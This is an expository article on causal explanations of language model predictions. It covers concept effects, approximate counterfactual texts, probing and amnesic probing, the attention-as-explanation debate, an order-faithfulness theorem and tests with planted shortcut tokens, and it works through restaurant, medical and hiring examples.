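# Causal explanations of language model predictions for safety and trust, and the limits of current methods

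## What counts as a causal explanation of a language model's prediction?

A causal explanation of a language model's prediction describes how the model's output would change if something expressed in the input text, such as a patient's cough or a job applicant's gender, were different and everything that should stay the same did. "Language model" here means any program that has learned from a large body of text to turn new text into an output, which may be a diagnosis, a hiring decision or a star rating. These programs contain millions or billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can tell why a program made a prediction just by looking at them. Researchers have therefore developed explanation methods, which are separate procedures that produce an account of a given model's predictions. The model in question is called the explained model and is usually written *f*. Many of these methods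 identify what tends to accompany a prediction, while causal methods are meant to measure what changes it.

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) illustrates the task with a restaurant review: "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." The review has a rating of four stars out of five. Suppose a model, given only the text, also predicts four. The task is to explain how the mention of the rude waiter affected that prediction.

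The size of an effect depends on the alternative. In the example, the rating would rise to five stars if the waiter were friendly or if the review didn't mention him. For the lobster, the rating would fall to two stars if the lobster were terrible, but only to three if the review didn't mention it. An effect is therefore always the effect of a change from one value to another, such as from rude to friendly or from rude to unmentioned, and "the effect of the waiter" is shorthand for the effect of one such change.

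### Concepts and words

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Many explanation methods give each token a score, so the word "rude" in a restaurant review might be highlighted in red. Other methods work with concepts. A concept is a property that a person can name and that a text expresses, such as the quality of the service. A diner who complains of waiting forty minutes for the bill expresses the same low opinion of the service as one who calls the waiter rude, and a text may reveal its writer's gender or profession without mentioning either.

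Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, argue that concepts suit the people who must act on a prediction, because a person can take in a few named properties more easily than a long text. They also concede that most research on explanation has focused on tokens or free-text rationales. However, someone has to list the concepts in advance. If the model reacts to the length of a review and length is not on the list, the explanation will not reveal it.

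A local explanation gives the effect of a concept on the model's prediction for one text, while a global explanation gives its effect across the whole population of texts. For example, an applicant rejected by a screening model needs a local explanation, but a company choosing between two screening models needs a global one. Abraham and colleagues consider the local question, why the model gave this output for an actual input, more practical.

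### The causal graph

To work out either kind of effect, an analyst needs a view of what causes what. A causal graph records that view as a diagram, with an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) includes a causal graph for restaurant reviews. In it, an unobserved state of the world influences food, service, ambiance and noise, and these four concepts influence both the text and the star rating. Another unobserved factor, which covers things like style and length, influences only the text, and the text is the input to the explained model. The graph is only an outline of the data-generating process, which also specifies exactly how each variable follows from its causes and includes all the chance influences. The graph reflects beliefs that can be wrong, typically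 those of the domain expert who draws it.

A confounder is a factor that influences both the concept under study and something else that affects the prediction. A good restaurant manager tends to hire polite waiters and good cooks. Reviews that complain about the service will therefore often complain about the food as well, and their low ratings are partly the kitchen's doing. Nobody has a record of how good each manager is, so the analyst blocks the influence further along, by comparing only reviews with the same food, ambiance and noise. (Gat and colleagues call these concepts confounders too, although strictly they lie on the path that leads from the common cause to the text.)

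A collider is a variable in a causal graph that two arrows point to. The star rating is a collider because food and service both influence it. Comparing only reviews with the same rating is a mistake because it creates an association between food and service, even if the two are unrelated in the restaurants themselves. Among four-star reviews, for example, those with a rude waiter most likely had excellent food, since something must have made up for the bad service.

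A mediator is a variable through which the concept affects the outcome. For example, a severe cough can make the throat sore, and the sore throat then accounts for part of the cough's effect on a diagnosis. An analyst who compares only patients with equally sore throats misses that part of the effect.

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose framework all this work uses, devised the back-door criterion, a test for which variables to hold fixed. A set of variables meets the criterion if it contains no effect of the concept and blocks every path between the concept and the outcome that begins with an arrow into the concept. Food, ambiance and noise together meet it for the effect of service. With the star rating added, the set would fail, because service influences the rating. For some graphs, no amount of data can determine an effect, and Gat and colleagues restrict their claims to graphs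 where the effect can be determined.

### Observing a value and setting it

Analysts hold these things fixed so that they can infer what would happen under an intervention from what they observe. Pearl's notation distinguishes the two. E[f(X) | C = c] is the average prediction over texts in which the concept C happens to have the value c. E[f(X) | do(C = c)] is the average prediction if someone set C to c in every case without changing C's causes.

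A made-up example shows how much an observed difference can depart from a causal effect. Suppose half of all restaurants have a good manager and half a bad one. Under a good manager, the service is good four times out of five and so, independently, is the food. Under a bad manager, each is good one time in five. The model predicts two stars, plus one if the review praises the service and two if it praises the food. Among reviews with good service, 68 per cent also praise the food, and the average prediction is 4.36. Among reviews with bad service, only 32 per cent praise the food, and the average is 2.64. The observed difference is 1.72 stars. If the service were instead set independently of the manager, the food would be good in half of all cases either way. The averages would be 4 and 3, and the difference would be the one star that the model adds for service. The other 0.72 stars in the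 observed difference arise because good food is more common where the service is good.

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Association concerns which things occur together, such as how the model rates reviews that complain about the service. Intervention concerns what would happen on average if someone changed something, such as how the model would rate reviews if every waiter were rude. Counterfactuals concern a case that has already occurred. For example, if a diner met a rude waiter and wrote a review, what would the model have predicted had the waiter been friendly? An answer at one level does not generally provide an answer at the next, because two systems can produce the same observed frequencies and still respond differently to an intervention.

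### The effect on average and the effect on one text

The causal concept effect, or CaCE, is the average change in the model's output when someone sets a concept to one value instead of another:

CaCE(C, c → c′) = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]

The individual causal concept effect, or ICaCE, is the same change for one particular text x:

ICaCE(x, C → c′) = E[f(X′) | x, do(C = c′)] − f(x)

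X′ is the text that would have been written in the same circumstances if C had been set to c′. The formula includes an expectation because the same circumstances could produce more than one text. For example, the same diner could have phrased a review of the same evening in several ways. Toker and colleagues fix every chance influence in their definition, so there is only one counterfactual text, x′, and the effect is f(x′) − f(x).

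For a model that rates reviews, f(x) is a list of five probabilities, one per rating. With invented figures for the lobster review:

| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x), rude waiter | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| f(x′), friendly waiter | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| ICaCE | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.18 | −0.10 | +0.40 |

Changing the waiter from rude to friendly lowers the probability of four stars along with that of the lower ratings, because five stars becomes much more likely. The drop in four stars would therefore be misleading on its own. The expected rating rises from 3.60 to 4.46, so the rude waiter lowered the predicted rating for this review by 0.86 stars compared with a friendly one.

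Averaging such differences over many pairs of texts gives an estimate of the CaCE. Abraham and colleagues computed these averages for BERT, an early Google language model that they had trained further to rate reviews. Changing service from negative to positive raised the model's predicted rating by 1.42 stars on average, compared with 0.98 for human raters. For food, the two figures were close, at 1.90 and 1.84. Both sets of figures put the four concepts in the same order, and Abraham and colleagues call them well aligned. The gap for service still matters, because an explanation of the model has to give a concept's effect on the model, which can differ from its effect on human readers.

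Because the CaCE is an average, it can be zero even when a concept affects every prediction. For example, if changing an applicant's gender raises the score by 0.2 for half the applicants and lowers it by 0.2 for the other half, the CaCE is zero.

### Why nobody observes the counterfactual text

The model's predictions are the easy part of the formula to compute. Anyone with access to the model can run it on as many versions of a review as they like, whereas a patient in a drug trial cannot both take the drug and not take it.

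The difficulty is obtaining x′, the review the same diner would have written after the same evening with a friendly waiter. We can't observe this review because that evening never happened, and a contented diner might not have written one at all. To derive x′, an analyst would need the complete data-generating process and the value of every chance influence on the evening. Gat and colleagues point out that nobody has these for real texts.

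When the process that generates a text is known, Pearl's procedure computes a counterfactual by inferring the chance influences in the actual case (abduction), setting the concept to its new value (action), and rerunning the process with the same chance influences (prediction). Toker and colleagues can follow this procedure because they built an artificial world in which equations assign the concept values and a language model, with its randomness switched off, writes the texts. Their counterfactuals are exact, but only for that world.

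Everyone else uses an approximate counterfactual, a text that a person writes, a model generates or a search retrieves to stand in for the missing one. For the lobster review, Abraham and colleagues give "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter." The "but" has become "and" because a friendly waiter no longer contrasts with the lobster. Swapping only the adjective would have left the "but" in place. Editors must judge how far a change should spread through a text, and their judgements differ. Abraham and colleagues collected 176 pairs of differing edits made from the same review with the same goal. When other people rated the edited texts, most pairs were within one star of each other by majority vote, and most differed only slightly in average rating. Such differences are tolerable in an average over thousands of texts but matter more for a single text, because one star is about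 as large as the whole effect of service on the human ratings.

### Direct and total effects

In the restaurant graph, no aspect of the meal influences another, but Gat and colleagues also give a medical example in which one symptom can cause another. A patient writes to an online health service about a severe, persistent cough, a sore throat and a reduced sense of taste. A doctor reads the message with the help of a model that estimates the likelihood of various diseases. In the assumed graph, one disease causes both the cough and the loss of taste, another causes the sore throat, and a severe cough can also make the throat sore. The loss of taste is therefore a confounder (in the loose sense above) for the effect of the cough, and the sore throat is a mediator.

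The direct effect of the cough is its effect apart from anything it does to the throat. To estimate it, Gat and colleagues told the language model GPT-4 to weaken the cough and keep the other two symptoms fixed. GPT-4 returned a message with a mild cough and the other sentences unchanged. The total effect also includes the milder cough's effect on the throat. To estimate that, they told GPT-4 to keep only the loss of taste fixed and mentioned that a cough can affect the throat. The throat was much the same in one of the two resulting texts and only slightly sore in the other.

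Either text could be right, since a milder cough may or may not cause a sore throat. Gat and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may not generate texts with sore throats as often as mild coughs actually cause them, and they suggest generating several texts and possibly reweighting them. With two texts per instruction, the example shows that a prompt can include the distinction, but not how reliably a model's texts will reflect it.

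A doctor needs the direct effect to learn how much the description of the cough itself contributed, and the total effect to learn what the model would have predicted for the same patient with a milder cough. The choice is more contentious in hiring. In one of the artificial worlds of Toker and colleagues, gender influences the label of an applicant's quality only through mediators such as education and work experience, so it has a total effect on the label but no direct effect. Measurement can't determine which effect is relevant to whether a screening model treats men and women fairly, so anyone asking that question has to decide which one they mean.

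### Faithful, plausible and model-agnostic

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the prediction, and plausibility is how convincing it sounds to a person. "One star off for the rude waiter" is plausible because most people would rate the restaurant that way. But suppose the model had learned from its training data that long reviews tend to be negative, a pattern Gat and colleagues use as an example, and now rates by length alone. Then the explanation about the waiter would be false. The faithful explanation would be "the review is short", which hardly anyone would believe.

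Toker and colleagues stress that a faithful explanation reflects how the model behaves, whether that behaviour rests on real causes or accidental correlations. An explanation's agreement with common sense is therefore not evidence that it is faithful. According to Gat and colleagues, there is no generally accepted formal definition of faithfulness, and researchers use various stand-ins, such as how stable an explanation is under small changes to the input or how well it helps someone predict the model's output. They think the definition should include causality, with order-faithfulness as the minimum requirement. An explanation is order-faithful if it ranks one change above another exactly when the first has the larger true effect. Even an accurate estimate of a concept's effect shows only how much the model's output changes, not the computation behind the change.

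Methods also differ in what they need from the model, and papers define "model-agnostic" differently. Abraham and colleagues apply the term to every method they test because each keeps the explanation separate from the model. Yet several of those methods need the model's weights, and one, CausaLM, needs its training procedure to train a counterpart whose internal representation no longer carries the concept. Gat and colleagues reserve the term for methods that need no access to the explained model during training and can therefore explain many models. By that standard, CausaLM and the S-Learner are both model-specific. The S-Learner uses no weights, but it requires a new small statistical model fitted to the outputs of each model it explains.

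From here on, "model-agnostic" has a narrower sense and describes a method that needs only the explained model's outputs on chosen texts and can also be applied to other models. Counterfactual texts suit such methods because they do not depend on the explained model. Once someone has written the lobster review with the friendly waiter, it can be used with any model that rates restaurants.

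## Why is an explanation built on correlations not enough?

A language model can encode information about a text without using it to make a prediction. The model converts each text into long lists of numbers, called an internal representation. Someone might be able to work out a restaurant reviewer's gender from the representation of the review, even if the model would predict the same rating whether the reviewer was a man or a woman. An explanation that cited gender would then mention something the model encodes but doesn't use.

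In *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) reviewed more than 110 explanation methods. They distinguish research into what knowledge a model encodes from research into why it makes certain predictions, and they regard only the second as causal. For example, a translation model may encode a sentence's grammatical structure without using it to translate.

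### What a model encodes and what it uses

Researchers usually find out what a model encodes by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property such as a word's part of speech from the model's representation of that word. A successful probe shows that the representation contains this information, but not that the model uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) cite earlier work that supports this caution. Hewitt and Liang found that probes can do better than chance even at predicting meaningless labels, and Ravichander and colleagues found that models encode linguistic properties their task doesn't require.

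Elazar and colleagues therefore removed the property from the representations of BERT, a model that predicts words from their context, and checked whether the model's behaviour changed. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property from the representations, deleted the directions the classifier relied on, and repeated both steps until a new linear classifier did barely better than always guessing the most common value. They then passed the altered representations to BERT's final step, which predicts the word.

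Deleting anything from a representation may do damage, so as a control they also deleted the same number of randomly chosen directions. The table gives the results in per cent. The input in these tests included the word BERT had to predict, and before any deletion BERT predicted it correctly about 94 per cent of the time.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the commonest value | BERT's accuracy without the property | BERT's accuracy without random directions |
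|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine categories | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse categories | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The probes identified where phrases start and end far more accurately than chance, yet BERT predicted words just as well after that information was removed. Removing the coarse parts of speech lowered its accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 for the random deletion. Across the six properties, a probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much BERT's predictions worsened when the property was removed.

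Removing part-of-speech information also damaged BERT's predictions of some kinds of word more than others. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". When Elazar and colleagues hid the word BERT had to predict, removing the information lowered its accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82 to 17 per cent, but on nouns only from 43 to 34.

Some results are weaker than others. Elazar and colleagues conclude that grammatical relations matter for word prediction, but they had to delete 738 directions to remove them, and deleting 738 random directions was almost as harmful. When the word was hidden, BERT's accuracy was 4.67 per cent after either deletion. By Elazar and colleagues' own rule, there is no evidence that the model uses a property if a random deletion does as much damage as removing that property.

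A second control tested whether the procedure had deleted other properties along with the intended one. Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct value of the removed property and retrained its final step. Accuracy recovered fully for most properties but only to 74 per cent for grammatical relations, so deleting those had removed other information too. They note that the procedure removes only what a linear classifier can find, and they advise caution in interpreting the results causally. The main test altered only the last layer, so phrase boundaries may still matter earlier in the network.

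Even a perfect removal of a property would show only how the model behaves without access to it. The causal concept effect instead compares two values of the property, such as rude and friendly service from the waiter.

### The dispute over attention

Many language models have a component called attention, which gives each position in a text a weight, with the weights adding up to one. The model bases its prediction on a weighted average of the numbers at those positions. If the word "waste" has the largest weight in a film review, that does not by itself show that the word made the prediction negative.

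In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, mainly using recurrent networks, an older kind of language model that processes a text word by word. They argued that if the weights explain predictions faithfully, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

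The agreement test compared the attention on each word with how sensitive the prediction was to that word and how much the prediction changed when the word was left out. In a recurrent network, the agreement between attention and sensitivity averaged between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the task, where 0 means no agreement in ranking and 1 means perfect agreement. In a simpler network that processes each word separately, the averages were between 0.48 and 0.84. A likely reason for the difference is that the numbers at each position in a recurrent network may depend on the whole text, so a large weight on the position of "waste" may also reflect other words.

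Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. In one negative film review, they moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the predicted score stayed at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights for that review typically changed the score by only 0.006. Using an automatic search, they found very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction for many other texts. Detecting diabetes in hospital records was an exception. When the model had predicted diabetes, changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words revealed the diagnosis.

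Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the results on agreement but objected to the altered weights. A model learns to compute its attention weights along with everything else it learns. Jain and Wallace had instead replaced the weights for each text separately, either by shuffling them or by searching for alternatives, and had not shown that any trained model would produce such weights. Film reviews in the data averaged 179 words, so there were many ways to combine the positions into the same score. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false.

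To make the test fairer, they trained a rival model to give the same predictions as the original with attention weights as different as possible. They managed this on all four data sets they tried, though the weights differed less from the original's than those that Jain and Wallace's search had found. They also tested whether the weights were useful elsewhere by building them into a simple model that looks at each word in isolation. On film reviews, this model scored 0.905 out of 1 with the original's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the rival's. The original's weights therefore carry real information about which words matter. (For one medical data set, the rival's weights worked just as well.)

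The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that models can reach similar predictions with different attention weights, and they think this should worry anyone who wants a single faithful account from those weights. They defend attention as a source of plausible explanations and as a partial view of a model's workings. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) used tasks where attention does agree with other measures of importance to test people's trust and reliance, and still concluded that attention cannot serve as an explanation. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) describes the debate as unlikely to end soon.

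*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) raises the more practical objection that methods designed to score words by their importance to a prediction already exist, so there is little reason to use attention for this. But even a faithful score for each word would not show what the model would have predicted if the waiter had been friendly.

### How a correlation can produce the wrong ranking

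In the earlier example with good and bad managers, confounding made an effect look larger than it was. It can also make the smaller of two effects look like the larger. Suppose a model gives every restaurant review a score of 0.1, plus 0.6 if the food was good and another 0.2 if the room was quiet. Service does not affect the score. The food is good in 80 per cent of the reviews with good service and in 20 per cent of those with bad service. Half the rooms are quiet, regardless of the food or service.

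An analyst who can't see the formula compares average scores. Quiet rooms add 0.1 to the average whatever the service, so the averages are:

- good service: 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.68
- bad service: 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.32

The difference is 0.36, and the analyst attributes it to service. The same comparison for noise gives 0.2, which is correct because noise is unrelated to the other concepts. The analyst therefore reports that service matters more than noise, even though service has no effect. More reviews would not help, because the average difference would converge to 0.36.

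The remedy is to compare only reviews with equally good food:

| | Good service | Bad service | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good food | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Bad food | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| All reviews | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

Within each row for food, service makes no difference, so its estimated effect is zero and noise correctly ranks above it. This works only because the analyst knows how good the food was in each review and some reviews combine good service with bad food or the reverse. If the two always went together, the analyst would have no reviews with the same food quality but different service to compare.

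### Order-faithfulness

An explanation that ranks service above noise fails even a modest test of accuracy. Lyu and colleagues found, however, that studies of faithfulness typically measure it in only one way and often reach incompatible results. The methods they list range from checking explanations against axioms to asking people to judge them.

Gat and colleagues define order-faithfulness, their minimum requirement, formally. Let S be the score that an explanation method gives to a change in a concept. The method is order-faithful for two changes, C₁ from c₁ to c₁′ and C₂ from c₂ to c₂′, if

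E[S(f, C₁, c₁ → c₁′)] > E[S(f, C₂, c₂ → c₂′)]

holds exactly when

CaCE(C₁, c₁ → c₁′) > CaCE(C₂, c₂ → c₂′).

The expectation E is an average over data sets drawn from the same data-generating process. In the restaurant example, the simple comparison estimates an effect of 0.36 for service and 0.2 for noise, but the true effects are 0 for service and 0.2 for noise, so the condition fails.

The requirement is lenient in that only the order of effects has to be right, so a method that doubled every effect would pass. It also concerns average effects, so a method could pass and still be wrong about why a model rejected a particular applicant. Because effects have signs, a change that lowers the score by 0.5 ranks below a change that does nothing, and anyone interested in the size of effects has to account for the sign.

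### The theorem and its proof

Gat and colleagues prove a theorem with two parts:

1. A method that uses approximate counterfactuals is order-faithful for every data-generating process and every pair of changes.
2. For every data-generating process, there is a slightly modified process, a model and a pair of changes for which a non-causal method is not order-faithful.

Both parts depend on how they define the methods. An approximate counterfactual x̃ is a text for which the model's prediction equals its prediction for the true counterfactual x′, apart from an error that averages zero:

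f(x̃) = f(x′) + ε, with E[ε] = 0

A non-causal method is any calculation that uses only a record of the texts, the model's predictions and the value of the concept in each text. Comparing average scores is one example.

Part one holds because the errors average to zero over all texts, so the average prediction for the approximate counterfactuals equals the average for the true ones. That average is the average prediction if someone set the concept to its new value, E[f(X) | do(C = c′)]. The same holds for the old value. The method subtracts one average from the other, so on average it gives exactly the CaCE. Scores that equal the true effects on average must also be in the right order.

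For part two, Gat and colleagues construct a case in which the records stay the same while the true order of the effects reverses. They start with a process and a model f for which the non-causal method ranks every pair of changes correctly, since otherwise there is nothing to prove. They pick a concept C₁ that no other concept influences, and another concept C₂. Suppose the effect of C₁ is larger by an amount d. (If it is smaller, the same argument works with the signs reversed.)

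They then add an unobserved confounder, C₀, which influences both C₁ and the model's output. It has three possible values:

- When C₀ is 0, C₁ always has its old value c₁.
- When C₀ is 1, C₁ always has its new value c₁′.
- When C₀ is 2, C₁ has one of its other values, if there are any.

They choose the probabilities of the three values so that each value of C₁ is exactly as common as before. The texts are otherwise generated in the same way, so they look the same too.

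Next, they replace f with a new model:

f′(x) = f(x) − 2d · [C₁ = c₁′] + 2d · [C₀ = 1]

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false. Unless someone intervenes, the two statements are always both true or both false, so the added terms cancel and f′ gives every text the same score as f. The non-causal method therefore receives the same records and produces the same ranking.

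If someone intervenes to change C₁ from c₁ to c₁′, C₀ stays the same, because changing an effect does not change its cause. The model then subtracts 2d for the new value of C₁, with no matching change in the other term. The effect of C₁ is therefore 2d smaller than before, while the effect of C₂ is unchanged. C₁'s effect was larger than C₂'s by d and is now smaller by d. The true order has reversed but the method's ranking has not, so the ranking is wrong.

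(The formula in the paper has c₁ and C₀ = 0 in the brackets. With those values, the effect of C₁ would rise by 2d and the order would not reverse. The version above corrects the slip, and the theorem stands.)

In one version of the restaurant model, without service, half the restaurants have good food and, independently, half have quiet rooms. Good food has an effect of 0.6 and a quiet room 0.2, so d is 0.4. In a second version, the review site secretly attaches a badge, C₀, to reviews of restaurants with well-run kitchens, which are exactly the restaurants with good food. The new model starts at 0.1, subtracts 0.2 for good food, and adds 0.8 for the badge and 0.2 for a quiet room.

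| | Difference in average scores, either model | True effect, old model | True effect, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good food instead of bad | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Quiet room instead of noisy | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In the records, good meals come with a badge, so their reviews still score 0.6 higher. But if a badly run kitchen served a good meal for once, the new model would lower the review's score.

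The badge also addresses an oddity in the proof, which is that the model f′ responds to C₀ directly, although a language model receives only text. Gat and colleagues suggest that C₀ could instead alter the text before it reaches the model, while the explanation method receives only the original.

### What the theorem leaves open

The conclusion of part one depends mostly on the assumption that the errors average zero. If approximate counterfactuals give the right predictions on average, they naturally give the right average effects. It is harder to know whether the approximate counterfactuals used in practice give the right predictions on average, and we can find out only by measurement.

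Errors could easily be mostly in one direction. A language model told to make the waiter in a review friendly might make the whole review more enthusiastic. Suppose two changes have true effects of 0.20 and 0.15, and the errors lower the estimate of the larger effect by 0.08 on average. The estimates will then average 0.12 and 0.15, which puts the effects in the wrong order, and more data will not correct this. Gat and colleagues recommend averaging over several counterfactuals for each text, which reduces random errors but not errors that all the counterfactuals share.

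However, the assumption is stronger than it needs to be. If the errors raised both estimates by the same amount, the estimates would still rank the effects correctly. The order reverses only if the errors raise the smaller effect's estimate relative to the larger's by more than the gap between the two effects.

Part two shows that a non-causal method can fail, but nothing in the proof suggests that such failures are common. The modification is small only in the sense that it adds one variable and two arrows to the causal graph. In the example, the badge is worth 0.8, more than any other feature of the review, and it coincides perfectly with good food.

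The earlier example, with service and food, is better evidence of a practical problem because it doesn't need a hidden variable or an unusual model. It also shows how strong the correlation has to be to make the ranking wrong. Service gets undeserved credit equal to 0.6 times the gap in how often the food is good, so the example's gap of 60 percentage points gave 0.36. Service ranks above noise only when the gap is more than about 33 points. Below that, the ranking is right, but service still gets credit for an effect it doesn't have.

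The theorem also divides existing methods less neatly than its wording suggests. Matching, one of the two approaches that Gat and colleagues recommend, compares existing reviews that agree on all the observed concepts except one. It would also give a wrong estimate in the hidden badge example, because every matching review with good food would carry a badge. Part one doesn't cover that case because the errors would not average zero. LIME and SHAP alter the input and run the model again, so they use more than existing records and fall outside part two's definition of non-causal methods. The theorem applies to them only if their altered texts satisfy the assumption in part one.

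Finally, the theorem covers only causal graphs from which the effect can be determined, and the construction in part two seems not to meet this condition. In the world with the badge, the old model and the new one produce identical records, so no analysis of those records could reveal the effect of food. An analyst would have to suspect that there was a badge and then experiment, for instance by removing it and running the model again.

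### Do all explanations have to be causal?

Gat and colleagues conclude that true interpretability is inseparable from causality. This claim is much broader than their theorem, and a reasonable objection is that people want explanations for many purposes. Lyu and colleagues write that explainability has no established technical definition, and that explanations for developers and end users can have entirely different forms and goals.

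Some of these purposes don't require causal effects. A linguist may want to know whether a translation model has learned grammar, regardless of whether the model uses it. An engineer concerned about privacy may want to know whether someone could recover the writer's gender from stored representations, even if no prediction depends on it. Correlations are also good enough for some forecasts. In the restaurant example, someone who knows only that the service was good will predict the score more accurately by guessing 0.68 instead of 0.32.

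Wiegreffe and Pinter describe another purpose for explanations. Some researchers define an explanation as a plausible account of a decision that need not match how the decision was actually made, much like the stories people tell to justify what they have done. By that definition, an explanation succeeds if people find it convincing, even if another explanation would fit the same prediction.

These uses are legitimate, but a causal explanation is needed when someone wants to know what a prediction depended on or what would change it. A restaurant owner who hears that service is worth 0.36 might retrain the waiters and leave the kitchen alone. The model's scores would not change. The forecast based on service would also fail, because good service would no longer be such a reliable sign of good food.

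Plausible explanations are a problem when people mistake them for faithful ones. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* argues for defining and evaluating faithfulness separately from plausibility. Lyu and colleagues cite studies of models that predict reoffending, college admission and credit, where an unfaithful explanation could hide a model's reliance on race or gender and convince users that the model was harmless.

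## How would causal explanations make language systems safer?

An explanation makes a language system safer only if someone acts on it, for example by withholding the model, retraining it or choosing another. Gat and colleagues call faithful explanations imperative for safe deployment. This broad claim covers several narrower ones. A causal explanation might help a developer find shortcuts before release, detect reliance on race or gender, predict the model's behaviour on new data, choose between models, or check that a repair worked. For each of these tasks, the developer needs to know what would change the model's predictions.

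### Where correlations mislead a developer

A shortcut is a rule that a model learns from its training data and that would probably fail if the data changed slightly. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, describe models that judge film reviews and largely ignore the rest of the text when it contains a rating such as "7 / 10". Accuracy tests often miss shortcuts because the test data contain the same patterns. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, note that systems can use such patterns to answer correctly without clear evidence.

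Suppose a hospital uses a model to score patients' messages for urgency. Severe cases usually arrive through a form that adds the line "sent by your GP", and the model has learned to base its score only on that line. It gives a message 0.9 with the line and 0.2 without it. If 90 per cent of severe cases and 10 per cent of mild ones have the line, severe cases average 0.83 and mild ones 0.27. An analyst who compares the averages will attribute the difference of 0.56 to the severity of the symptoms. Changing the symptoms while keeping the line would show that severity has no effect on the score.

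At a second hospital, which doesn't use the form, the model gives every patient a score of 0.2, no matter how ill they are. An analyst who trusted the correlation would have expected the model to keep separating severe cases from mild ones.

Average causal effects can change with the data because they depend on the makeup of the population. If a certificate adds 0.2 to a model's score for junior job applicants only, its average effect is 0.10 when half the applicants are junior and 0.18 when 90% are. To predict behaviour on new data, a developer needs the effect for each group and some idea of how the mix of groups will change.

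Gat and colleagues also suggest that developers rank candidate models by their vulnerability to biases such as gender bias. Suppose 80 per cent of male applicants and 40 per cent of female applicants have long work experience. Model A adds 0.5 for long experience and ignores gender. Model B adds 0.2 for long experience and subtracts 0.1 for women.

| | Average gap between men and women | Gap at equal experience |
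|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.20 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.18 | 0.10 |

The average gap makes A look slightly worse, yet only B treats equally experienced men and women differently. An employer who objects to that should choose A. (If gender itself has shaped the applicants' careers, A's gap belongs to the total effect of gender.)

A developer might try to repair model B by removing names from applications, and could then check whether the model can still work out who the applicant is. It often can. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that demographic identity leaked from the prose of résumés without names in a study of nine models. But *Beyond the Name* (2026), which measures this kind of leakage with specially constructed résumés, warns that leakage does not establish an effect on hiring decisions. Finding demographic information with a probe would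 not establish such an effect either.

A better check is to run the same pairs of CVs through the model before and after the repair. The effect of gender should fall to about zero and the effect of experience should stay roughly the same. Both effects need to be measured, because a model that gives everyone the same score would also show no gender effect.

### Planted shortcuts

Developers checking a repair already know the fault, but when they look for shortcuts in a model before release, they may not know what to look for. To test whether explanations help, researchers plant a fault in a model and see whether an explanation method reveals it.

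Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in text classifiers by adding made-up tokens to some of the training texts. In the simplest case, one token determined the label. In another, the token counted only if a second token was also present, and in a third, the order of two tokens determined the label. They then tested the models on texts where only the planted tokens revealed the label. Models trained with the shortcut were at least 99.7 per cent accurate, while models trained without it were right half the time, no better than guessing. The models trained with the shortcut were therefore relying on the planted tokens, so a good explanation of their predictions should rank those tokens highest.

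The table shows the share of planted tokens in film reviews that each method ranked at the top. A gradient measures how strongly the output responds to tiny changes in the numbers that represent a token. LIME hides random sets of tokens and fits a simple formula to the resulting predictions.

| Method | Model | One token | Token with companion | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Recurrent network | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
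| Gradient times input | BERT | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Size of gradient | Recurrent network | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Size of gradient | BERT | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| LIME, 3,000 variations | Recurrent network | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| LIME, 3,000 variations | BERT | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

All three methods found the one-token shortcut in the recurrent network, but none did nearly as well when the shortcut needed a companion token. Results also depended on how the gradient was summarized. For BERT, using its overall size worked well, but averaging its components, which lets positive and negative numbers cancel, reduced the share to about 0.4.

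Bastings and colleagues therefore recommend using the size of the gradient to find simple word patterns in BERT. Developers who use a different model, or who are looking for a shortcut that doesn't consist of particular words, have less evidence for choosing a method. Each figure also comes from a single trained model.

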